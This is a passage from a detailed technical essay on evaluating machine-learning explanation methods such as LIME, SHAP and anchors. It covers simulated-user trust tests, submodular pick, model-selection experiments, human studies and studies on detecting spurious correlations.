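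Deletion is less suitable if the worry is that the model relied on a bad word at all. The earlier tree predicts "positive" if a review contains "superb" and otherwise checks for "moving". Suppose a review has both words and only "superb" is marked. The tree reached its prediction through "superb" alone, but it would still predict "positive" without that word, so the oracle labels the prediction trustworthy. LIME's user also trusts it, because with a constant of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 for each word, discounting "superb" lowers the surrogate's output only from 1.25 to 0.75. The user gets full credit for agreeing with the oracle, although both overlooked the tree's reliance on a marked word.

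The 0.5 cut-off also produces some odd verdicts. A prediction that drops from 0.95 to 0.52 without the marked words counts as trustworthy, although those words supplied most of the model's confidence, while one that drops from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as untrustworthy. In the book review, if the constant had been 0.50 instead of 0.40, the surrogate would have given 0.53 without "isbn", and the user would have trusted the prediction even though that untrustworthy word had the same weight.

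The oracle also doesn't check whether the prediction is correct. If a model calls a hostile review positive because it misreads approved words, the oracle still labels the prediction trustworthy. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024) excludes incorrect predictions, on the grounds that finding the error matters more in those cases than assessing trust. It defines a trustworthiness oracle as a function that takes an input, the prediction and its explanation, and returns true or false.

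One way to build such an oracle is to use the meanings of the words in the explanation. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2024) presents TOWER, a program that scores how closely each word is related to the predicted class. TOWER can average the scores, require most of the words to be related to the class, or accept a single related word. On the last setting, it would presumably label the book review's prediction trustworthy because of "wonderful", whereas the 2016 user rejected the prediction because of "isbn". The researchers tuned TOWER on models trained with increasing amounts of noise, which they assumed to be less trustworthy, and then compared its output with human labels.

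TOWER doesn't depend on deletion or need anyone to mark features first. But it would be a poor way to evaluate explainers, because an explainer that always listed sensible-looking words would make every prediction appear trustworthy, including those that the model based on headers. The 2016 oracle doesn't have this flaw because it uses only the black-box model.

Some "trust scores" don't measure a user's decision at all. In their malnutrition study, Ralinirina and colleagues assign one to each pairing of model and explainer. SHAP scores higher than LIME for the random forest (0.850 against 0.756) and XGBoost (0.799 against 0.640), while LIME scores higher for the neural network (0.812 against 0.729). The trust score rises with the fidelity measure that they interpret in the wrong direction, so LIME may have scored higher on the neural network partly because it picked features that mattered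 less.

### Random marks and perfect knowledge

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the untrustworthy features artificially. They picked a random quarter of the vocabulary, and most of those words have little influence on any prediction. Real leaks tend to involve a few influential words that appear together, like "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP" in a message header. LIME should find an influential word easily, but a group of words that appear together is harder because the model can use any of them and a ten-word explanation may not have room for all.

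Because the marks were random, nobody could choose them to suit LIME, and the test used the same kind of marks for all four explainers. For a more realistic test, the researchers would have had to decide which words a sensible reader distrusts, and others could have disputed their choice.

The assumption that users recognize every marked feature is more generous. A reader who doesn't know that "isbn" is a poor reason to call a review positive will not discount it, even if its weight is accurate. Real readers also may not do the subtraction, and LIME's list of weighted words doesn't include the constant they would need to reproduce the surrogate's total. They could start from the model's own probability, as Ribeiro did with 0.57. The simulated user's score is best read as what a well-informed, careful reader could achieve with the explanation, and it doesn't measure how many readers are like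 that.

### Penalizing a wrong start

The choice of starting point matters when the surrogate and the model disagree before any deletion. Suppose the model gives a review a positive score of 0.55 and the surrogate gives it 0.45. A user who starts from the surrogate's score then checks whether discounting changes a "negative" prediction that the model never made. The 2016 score does not account for this disagreement.

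Maas corrected for it by multiplying F1 by the share of test cases in which the explanation and the model start with the same class. As in his rerun of the first test, he compared LIME only with SHAP and Parzen, since the other two methods provide no weights. Besides the reviews, he used his synthetic tables, with and without the redundant features. For these, the oracle replaces marked values with a background value instead of deleting words. Noise is the share of cases whose label he replaced at random. Each cell gives the adjusted F1 in percent, as SHAP/LIME.

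| Data | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 96.8 / 95.8 | 92.3 / 84.0 | 98.5 / 93.9 | 96.7 / 94.9 | 93.9 / 97.3 |
| DVDs | 96.5 / 95.5 | 87.0 / 80.3 | 98.5 / 97.4 | 95.9 / 95.1 | 94.8 / 97.7 |
| Kitchen | 97.8 / 97.4 | 91.4 / 82.8 | 99.2 / 98.3 | 97.6 / 97.5 | 95.0 / 97.6 |
| Synthetic, 5% noise | 98.2 / 94.5 | 94.8 / 84.8 | 98.6 / 87.8 | 97.4 / 92.4 | 93.6 / 72.9 |
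| Synthetic, redundant, 5% noise | 98.3 / 95.6 | 96.3 / 85.9 | 98.3 / 91.4 | 98.2 / 90.5 | 93.1 / 76.8 |
| Synthetic, 30% noise | 97.9 / 91.5 | 88.3 / 70.1 | 98.0 / 87.0 | 97.6 / 90.5 | 90.5 / 62.8 |
| Synthetic, redundant, 30% noise | 98.1 / 89.0 | 92.9 / 78.5 | 98.3 / 90.7 | 96.6 / 84.3 | 90.2 / 60.6 |

SHAP scored highest everywhere except on decision trees trained on reviews, where LIME had also recovered more of the gold features. Parzen scored much lower than either on the reviews (34.8% to 68.3%) because its explanations often started with the wrong class.

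Most of SHAP's lead comes from the penalty. Without it, LIME and SHAP are within 1.4 points of each other for every model of the reviews except trees, and they tie at about 87% for nearest neighbours on the DVD reviews. The replication succeeded in the sense that LIME's scores without the penalty are within about two points of the 2016 results, except for nearest neighbours, where they are three to five points lower. On the synthetic trees with 5% noise and no redundant features, the penalty widens the gap from about two points to 21, because LIME started with the wrong class in a fifth of the cases.

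Maas is right that a reader should be wary of an explanation that adds up to the wrong class, but the penalty is crude. SHAP's credits add up to the model's output by design, so it was bound to score 100% on the new component, apart from one rounding error. Multiplying by the share of correct starts can also count one mistake twice, when a wrong start leads to a wrong decision about trust. A reader who starts from the model's probability, which is normally shown, avoids part of the problem.

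The synthetic tables are also biased towards SHAP in another way. If the background value lies in the same bin as the original value, the oracle changes the model's input only slightly, but LIME's user subtracts that bin's whole weight. Maas's version of SHAP filled in missing features from a summary of the background data, which is closer to what the oracle does.

A high adjusted score also doesn't prove that SHAP's user could tell which predictions deserved trust. On the synthetic trees with 5% noise and no redundant features, SHAP scored 93.6%, with 100.0% recall and 88.5% precision. A user who trusted every prediction would have had the same recall and precision if 88.5% of the predictions deserved trust.

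## Third test: judging the whole model

Trusting one prediction isn't enough to decide whether to use a model. People usually judge the whole model by its accuracy on held-out data, but this is misleading when those data share the flaws of the training data. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations (links between a feature and a label that won't hold in use) as the training set, so a model that relies on them still scores well. The newsgroup classifier reached 94% accuracy this way.

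An explanation can expose such a flaw, but it covers only one input. The word that decides one message may not appear in the next, and a reader may open a message in which a word that matters in thousands of others has no weight. *ExSum* (2022) points out that people support claims about a model's performance with statistics from a whole test set, but mostly draw claims about its behaviour informally from one or a few explanations. Reading every explanation would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a user is willing to read only *B* of them, and ask which *B* to show.

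### How submodular pick chooses

Their answer, submodular pick, starts by running LIME on every candidate input. It stores the results in a table W with one row per input and one column per feature, where W_ij is the absolute value of feature *j*'s weight in the explanation of input *i*. For text, the importance of a feature is

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

with the sum running over all inputs. A word that has the same weight in 100 reviews as another word has in one review is therefore ten times as important. The coverage of a set V of inputs is

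c(V) = sum of I_j over every feature *j* with a non-zero weight in at least one explanation in V

The best choice is the set of *B* inputs with the highest coverage. Finding it exactly is impractical for large collections, so the program builds a set greedily. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the input that raises coverage most, until it has *B* inputs.

Suppose the explanations for three documents list the features {a, b}, {a, b, c} and {d}, each with a weight of 1. Features a and b each appear in two explanations and have an importance of √2, or about 1.41. Features c and d each appear in one and have an importance of 1.

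| Document | Features | Coverage on its own | Gain once the second document is in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a, b | 2.83 | 0 |
| Second | a, b, c | 3.83 | already chosen |
| Third | d | 1 | 1 |

The program picks the second document and then the third. The first document has much higher coverage than the third, but by then the user has already seen a and b.

The name comes from a property of the coverage function. A function is submodular if adding an item to a set never increases the function more than adding it to a subset of that set. This guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum coverage. At any step, adding all *B* documents of the best possible set would close the gap between the current coverage and the best coverage. Their separate gains must add up to at least that gap, so at least one of these documents would close 1/B of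 it or more, and the greedy step does at least as well. After *B* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the best coverage, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

For two documents the guarantee is 75%. The greedy choice falls short, for example, when the explanations are {a, b, c}, {d, e, f} and {b, c, d, e}. It picks the third first because that one has the highest coverage, 5.66, and adding either of the others brings the total to 6.66. The first two together would cover all six features, for a total of 7.66.

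The guarantee concerns coverage, which is only loosely related to what a user learns. A feature counts as covered if a chosen explanation gives it any nonzero weight. If LIME fills up a ten-word list with words of negligible weight and "Posting" is one of them, then "Posting" is covered, and a message in which it decided the prediction adds no further coverage for that word. The procedure also ignores signs, because the table stores absolute values. Once the user has seen "not" count against a positive label in "not good", an explanation in which "not" counts in favour adds no coverage for that word either.

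The procedure is also slow. It needs a LIME explanation for every observation, which the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls a major challenge. At the speeds in the 2016 paper, 400 explanations would take about 20 minutes for a random forest and nearly three days for the Inception image network. Images also need a different importance formula, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, whereas a word such as "plot" is the same feature in every review. Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem to later work.

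Another way to summarize a model is to keep the explanations that best predict its outputs. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) treats each local explanation as a small model that can also make predictions for other inputs. An input counts as covered if at least one chosen explanation predicts the black-box model's output for it within a set error. The same greedy method and guarantee apply. On several datasets, five explanations imitated the black-box model on new data about as well as the full set of 500. On the Adult census data, the *ExplainReduce* selection matched or beat submodular pick's on this measure, but a single linear model for the whole dataset imitated the black-box model on new data better than all the local explanations did.

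A shortcut that affects one input in fifty hardly changes the average error, so a selection based on error may well leave it out. Submodular pick will eventually show it, because each new feature adds to coverage. Submodular pick is therefore the more natural choice for finding faults, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on that task.

### Choosing between two forests

The simulated user must pick the better of two classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the book and DVD reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other. With classes of equal size, a review that contained the feature came from the favoured class two times in three. In the test data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it did not help predict the class. A classifier that had learned to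 rely on these features would look good in validation and do worse on the test.

They then trained pairs of random forests, each with 30 trees, until a pair had validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other and test accuracies at least 5% apart. The validation set was a fifth of the 1,600 training reviews, so a single review was 0.31% of it. Both forests must therefore have classified the same number of validation reviews correctly, and validation accuracy could not help the user choose between them.

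The simulated user receives explanations of *B* validation reviews and marks every artificial feature that appears in the explanations as untrustworthy. It then applies the trust rule from the second test to the whole validation set, treating only the marked features as untrustworthy. It chooses the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions, and the choice is correct if that forest has the higher test accuracy.

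Ribeiro and colleagues averaged the results over 800 runs and plotted them against *B*. LIME did better than greedy deletion at every number of explanations, whether the reviews were chosen by submodular pick or at random. LIME with submodular pick did best, with a large lead over LIME with random reviews when the user saw only a few. Parzen's explanations led to choices only slightly better than guessing, so the researchers left them out of the chart.

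Parzen failed this test even though it did well on random forests in the second test, where a simulated user can earn a high F1 by trusting every prediction. In this test, a user who trusted every prediction would find no untrustworthy ones in either forest and would have to guess between them. LIME's success here is therefore better evidence that its explanations list the features that matter.

The effect of *B* also makes sense. An artificial feature appears in about 15% of validation reviews, so the chance that it is missing from *B* random reviews is 0.85^B. On average, five random reviews contain 56% of the artificial features, ten contain 80% and 20 contain 96%. The explanations can't list features that are missing from the reviews. Submodular pick can find artificial features sooner by choosing reviews whose explanations contain several that the user hasn't seen, but random choice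 nearly catches up by 20 reviews.

With 400 test reviews and an accuracy of, say, 80%, luck gives each forest's score a standard error of two points. The researchers kept training forests until they found a gap of five points, so some pairs probably owed part of their gap to luck. No explanation could have revealed that part, so even an ideal user would have made some wrong choices.

The other reason is that the simulated user uses the *B* explanations only to decide which features to mark, then judges the forests by a count over all 320 validation reviews. A person who had read ten explanations could not do this count without a program, and would have much less information if they judged the forests from those explanations alone.

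### The same paper's experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the simulation's conclusion directly by asking people to choose between two classifiers. Both were support vector machines that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One was the classifier from the newsgroup example, trained on the original messages, and the other was trained on a cleaned version without many of the words that don't generalize. To measure real-world accuracy, they collected 819 web pages for each class.

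| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test data | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the wrong classifier. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw six messages with six-word explanations from both classifiers side by side. The test had four versions, each combining an explanation method (LIME or greedy deletion) with a way of choosing the messages (submodular pick or random choice), and 100 people took part in each version.

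Most people chose correctly in every version. LIME did better than greedy deletion, and submodular pick did much better than random choice. The *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* survey puts the share of correct choices with randomly selected messages at 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The methods ranked in the same order as in the simulation, though these participants had to judge from six messages without a program to count for them. However, all 400 participants judged the same pair of classifiers, whereas the simulation applied one fixed rule to 800 comparisons.

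That comparison may have been unusually easy. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) object that one classifier agreed with people's beliefs about the subject and the other plainly didn't, so participants could choose by picking the more sensible-looking list of words. They ran a similar experiment with language models that answer questions about a passage. They paired a good model with either a very poor one, which always picked the first occurrence of the question's last word, or a middling one, which scored about 20 F1 points lower than the good model. The explanations highlighted the ten words scored highest by one of two gradient-based methods.

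| Comparison | Correct choices with plain gradients | Correct choices with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good against very poor | 89% | 95% |
| Good against middling | 85% | 52% |

Integrated gradients looked slightly better in the easy comparison and were no better than guessing in the harder one. In the harder comparison, half of the comments on them were complaints about irrelevant words. As González and colleagues acknowledge, those words may have reflected the model faithfully, and an engineer might have made better use of them. The study did not test LIME, but its results make it risky to generalize from one pair of very different classifiers.

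In the second experiment, people tried to repair the worse newsgroup classifier by removing words. Each saw ten messages with ten-word explanations and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ten people did this in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each. Five new people then worked on each of those ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

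Accuracy rose on the web pages, which the participants didn't know existed, and it rose more with submodular pick than with random messages. People removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 without it. At least half of the participants selected 174 of the 200, and all of them selected 68. These findings support the simulated result about submodular pick, but on a different task, since nobody had to choose between models. They also provide some evidence that ordinary people can recognize unsuitable words in a list. No group removed words without explanations, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from LIME.

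The husky and wolf experiment, probably the paper's best-known result, is a different kind of test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same photographs with explanations, and answered again.

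| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The result concerns whether explanations help people notice a flaw. It has no bearing on model choice or submodular pick, because there was only one classifier and everyone saw the same ten photographs. The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but the students were also seeing the pictures for a second time, after being asked how the classifier told the animals apart. The fall in trust is weaker evidence, because there was no good classifier that the students should have kept trusting. Explanations that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same fall.

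Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, fixed several of these problems with 242 participants and a similar set of photographs. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. One comparison group saw no explanations, and another saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier. Participants then predicted the classifier's output for new photographs without any explanation. By the last of three sessions, those who had seen no explanations were right 63% of the time, those who had seen the irrelevant maps 61%, and those who had seen explanations from Grad-CAM, the best method, 84%.

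Three of the six methods were significantly better than no explanation. LIME was not among the six, but occlusion, one of the three successful methods, like LIME hides parts of the image and records the change in output. The original finding therefore holds up reasonably well for this kind of flaw. None of the six methods helped with photographs of two fox species that a standard image network often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of the image influenced the network but not what about them mattered, so it can reveal reliance on snow but not on the shape of an ear.

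### Features that the user does not expect

The user in the forest simulation recognizes all ten artificial features and never mistakes an ordinary word for one. The results depend heavily on this assumption. If the user could recognize only five of the ten, it would never identify the other five, no matter how many explanations it saw or how well submodular pick chose them.

Real people seem to need explanations to notice suspicious features, even though a simulated user that already knows these features could search the reviews and delete them. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed the serious problems, although the words "Posting" and "Host" were in the text. Once an explanation lists these words, people only have to judge whether they should matter, which is much easier than finding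 them.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines how people do without that advantage. The researchers planted three signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Two of them, a hospital tag and a pattern of stripes, were visible, and the third was a blurred background. They called a model spurious if adding the signal to an image of another class switched the model's prediction to the class associated with the signal more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They tested four kinds of gradient-based heatmap; TCAV, which measures reliance on concepts the user names in advance; and influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction.

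The heatmaps usually picked out the tag when it was in the image and the model relied on it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But the heatmaps of normal models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map, so a user could easily conclude that a sound model was relying on the tag. None of the heatmap methods could reliably reveal the blur.

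Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model that classifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
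|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (a heatmap) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that received both TCAV explanations and a warning rejected the spurious model. The paper concludes that the methods are ineffective when the signal is unknown, which is right if explanations are supposed to be enough for people to decide whether to reject a model. But people who saw heatmaps or TCAV without a warning gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations rated the two the same. A median on a five-point scale is a coarse measure, but the difference suggests that the explanations raised some doubt.

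These results only partly apply to LIME. LIME should raise fewer false alarms of this kind, because it gives a weight near zero to a patch that doesn't affect the model's output. The blur would be as hard to show with LIME as with the heatmaps. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain. Text is easier in one respect, because LIME lists the words and the reader doesn't have to work out what a highlighted region contains.

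Even when an explanation consists of words, people can recognize a shortcut in it only if the explanation lists that shortcut. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted simple word shortcuts in text classifiers and found that some of the most popular explanation methods, in their usual configurations, did poorly at finding them. A shortcut can also influence a prediction by its absence. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to identify sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures, then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heatmap of one such error highlighted the sheep. An explanation built from the parts of one image cannot point to something missing from it, and LIME's word lists have the same limit.

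Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues that explanations contain more information about unknown signals than people can see. They first criticized the similarity scores, showing in a toy example that heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, so a high score by itself may mean little. Their own test replaces the human user with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple images. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each, then tested whether it could label the remaining models as spurious or normal from single explanations. The classifier scored 72% to 83% with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

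The classifier often succeeded on images that didn't contain the signal, so the explanations do contain traces of the flaw. But the signal was unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier had learned from 140 models labeled by whether they relied on it. A person inspecting one new model has no such examples, and Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't perceive the differences. Their result is a reason to look for better ways of reading explanations, but it doesn't support the assumption that users recognize a spurious feature on sight.

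A better defence of LIME is that the user only has to find something worth checking. In the newsgroup example, "Posting" looked odd in the explanation, and counting it in the training messages confirmed the suspicion. A false alarm does little harm if the user checks it before rejecting the model. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise a user who suspects a visible signal to take inputs that contain it and examine their explanations for the class associated with it.

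Looking at many explanations together can reveal possible shortcuts that nobody suspected. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work that found recurring shortcuts this way, by grouping similar heatmaps. Submodular pick also draws on the whole collection of explanations, but it selects for variety rather than repetition, so a user may see a strange feature only once and take it for an accident.

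Some candidates won't look strange. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, for example, "never" is much more common when the second sentence contradicts the first, and most readers would accept it as a good reason to predict a contradiction. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) therefore tests candidates without requiring anyone to find them suspicious. A language model reads training examples and proposes patterns, and a program keeps those statistically linked to a label. Another language model then rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the linked label falls, the classifier was relying on the wording.

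For models trained on the sentence pairs, this check confirmed nine of ten candidates for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For classifiers of film reviews, it confirmed none. A pattern in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava take their candidates from a language model, but the same check could be applied to the words that submodular pick covers, including those that look like good reasons.

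## Simulated users that learn from examples

In the trust test and the model-choice test, the simulated users followed rules that Ribeiro and colleagues had written. Such rules are easy to write when the user only has to discount some marked words, but much harder when the user has read a few explanations and must predict what the model will do with a different input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can make such predictions. They distinguish forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, in which the person already knows the output for one input and predicts the output for an edited version of it.

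Someone who can predict a model's output presumably understands something about the model. Simulatability is also easy to score, because the model's actual output is the right answer and nobody has to decide which features to trust.

### Applying an explanation to new inputs

Researchers who simulate a user still have to decide how the user applies an explanation of one input to others. This is simple for anchors, which are if-then rules. One anchor for the Adult census data is that the model almost always predicts an income of at most $50,000 for people who have never married and have no capital gain or loss. The simulated user applies this rule to everyone who meets those conditions and makes no prediction for anyone else.

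A LIME explanation has no such conditions. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin assumed that the user would apply it to every input within a chosen distance of the original. In their 2018 paper on anchors, they found that limiting the distance worked worse than requiring a minimum confidence from the surrogate, so they simulated two other kinds of LIME user: a naive user, who applies the explanation to every new input, and a cautious user, who makes a prediction only when the surrogate's probability for a class is above a cut-off.

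The table gives their results for a model that adds up the outputs of 400 small decision trees. Precision is the share of the user's predictions that are right, and coverage is the share of new inputs for which the user makes a prediction.

| Data | Precision, anchor | Precision, naive LIME user | Coverage, anchor | Coverage, cautious LIME user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
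| Reoffending | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |

Ribeiro and colleagues used the test answers to choose cut-offs that made the cautious user as precise as the anchor user. The cut-offs ranged from 67% to 91% across datasets and models, and no real user could have worked them out.

The naive user is less accurate than the anchor user, but it makes a prediction every time. For 100 people in the Adult data, it gets about 81 predictions right and 19 wrong. The anchor user makes about ten predictions, nearly all of them right, and none for the other 90 people. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people who are often confidently wrong can't be said to understand a model. That is a fair reason to prefer anchors, but someone who needs an answer in every case might still do better with LIME.

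Twenty-six students also did the task, with instructions to predict only when very confident, and no single rule fits all their behaviour. After one LIME explanation on the Adult data, they made predictions for 89% of the new cases and were right 68% of the time, roughly as the naive user does. On the reoffending data, they made predictions for only 55% of cases and were right 98% of the time. With one anchor on the Adult data, every prediction they made was right, and they made predictions for 43% of cases, although the average anchor covers about 10%. They may have seen an unusually broad anchor, or learned something from the ten unexplained predictions they saw first.

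### Training an agent in place of the rule

In 2022, Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replaced the written rule with a machine learning model, which they call an agent. Their method, SimEvals, has three steps:

1. The researcher builds a collection of observations. Each contains whatever a participant in a study would see, such as a row of census data and its LIME explanation, and comes with the correct answer to the question that the participant would face.
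2. The agent trains on some of these observations, much as people do practice questions with feedback.
3. The researcher measures the agent's accuracy on observations that it has not seen.

The researcher trains a separate agent for each explainer and another for a baseline without explanations. If the agent with LIME does better than the baseline agent, LIME's explanations contain information that this agent can use for the task. As in the trust test, the researcher still decides what the agent sees and which answers are correct, but doesn't need to know how to use the explanation.

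In an earlier version of the work, Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation can help someone with a task only if it contains the information the task requires. Agents can therefore rule out explainers that don't provide this information before anyone pays for a study with people. The method isn't meant to predict how accurate people will be.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The human figures for the task of predicting outputs come from Hase and Bansal's study. For the other two tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 for each explainer and 20 for each baseline. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it. The margins of error in the table are for 95% confidence.

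| Task | Shown to the user | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output (16 training examples) | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Say whether raising a feature raises the output (1,000 training examples) | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
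| Detect a missing-value error (1,000 data points per question) | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The best explainer depends on the task. For both agents and people, LIME did much better than SHAP on the counterfactual question and much worse on the missing-value error. A general ranking of the two would therefore be little help in choosing one for a particular task.

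The reason for the reversal is fairly easy to work out. In the counterfactual task, a model priced furniture by height and length, and the user had to say whether a longer item would cost more. Suppose that tables fetch the highest price at a length of 150 cm and less on either side. SHAP credits a table's length with the difference between its price and the average price over other lengths. Tables of 140 cm and 160 cm then get the same positive credit, although extra length would raise the price of one and lower the price of the other. A straight line fitted around each table slopes upwards for the shorter one and downwards for the longer one, which is exactly what the user needs to know. (Chen and colleagues presumably ran LIME with binning switched off, since its default weights would have much the same problem as SHAP's credits.)

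For the missing-value task, Chen and colleagues replaced the ages of some high earners in the Adult data with the average age, 38, as badly written software might do when ages are missing. A model trained on these data learns that people aged exactly 38 tend to be rich. SHAP's credit for age depends on the exact age, so it jumps at 38. LIME either puts 38 in a bin with neighbouring ages or fits a line through them, and both probably hide most of the jump. SHAP is therefore good at finding this error, although the same dependence on exact values made it useless for the furniture question.

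The agent needed more than one explanation to detect the error reliably. Its accuracy with SHAP was 63% when each question contained one data point, 84% with ten and almost 100% with a hundred. Because of this result, Chen and colleagues showed people scatter plots of 1,000 explanations in their study. The error was also harder to detect when it affected fewer high earners. With SHAP, the agent was always right when the error affected 30% of them, but its accuracy averaged 82% when the error affected 10%, with large differences between runs.

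In two cases, people scored below the 50% or so that guessing should give, by more than the margin of error. People with SHAP were right 41.4% of the time on the furniture question, and people with only the model's predictions were right 40.7% of the time on the missing-value error. Chen and colleagues describe such results as no better than guessing, but people who guess shouldn't do this badly. They may have followed some plausible rule that happened to fail on the questions they got.

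### Reading the answer off the explanation

The results for predicting outputs are harder to interpret, because the agent saw an explanation of the same input whose output it had to predict. The LIME explanation included the surrogate's weights, its constant, their sum and the surrogate's prediction. Since a surrogate imitates the model, the agent could do very well by copying that prediction. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent only the weights, its accuracy after 16 examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, so LIME's lead over no explanation shrank from 12 points to four.

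SHAP's credits also reveal the model's output, and an agent with SHAP reached 94.5% after 16 examples. A high score in this test shows that the explanation contains the answer, but not that it helps someone understand the model.

Hase and Bansal designed their study to rule this out. Their participants, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, took 39 tests in total. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. The student then reviewed the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again, without seeing explanations of those inputs. In the counterfactual test, students saw an explanation of the original input and had to predict the model's output for an edited version, which had no explanation. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the model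 was wrong as often as it was right, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true label.

Chen and colleagues' agent and Hase and Bansal's students were therefore doing different tasks. The figure of 81.9% for people also combines two kinds of test. It is a baseline of 70.7% plus an average gain of 11.25 points, and both numbers pool the forward and counterfactual tests on the Adult census data. For forward simulation alone, with census data and film reviews combined, LIME's gain was 5.7 points with a margin of 9 points, so it could easily be zero. The agents did reproduce the order of LIME, anchors and no explanation, but three items fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

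Even the 11-point gain should be treated with some caution. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on two kinds of data, and LIME on census data was the only one of the ten combinations with a clear effect (p = 0.014). A standard correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005, which this result does not meet.

On film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by only one point, and one of the test questions suggests why. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when three words were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". LIME's explanation of the original sentence had a constant of 0.91 and gave five words weights below 0.04 in absolute value. The changed words were among the five, but nobody would guess from such small weights that replacing them could switch the label. The fault was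 in the surrogate, so an agent could have done little better with this explanation.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with more correct answers, although they could not rule out a modest link. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging explanations by how convincing people find them.

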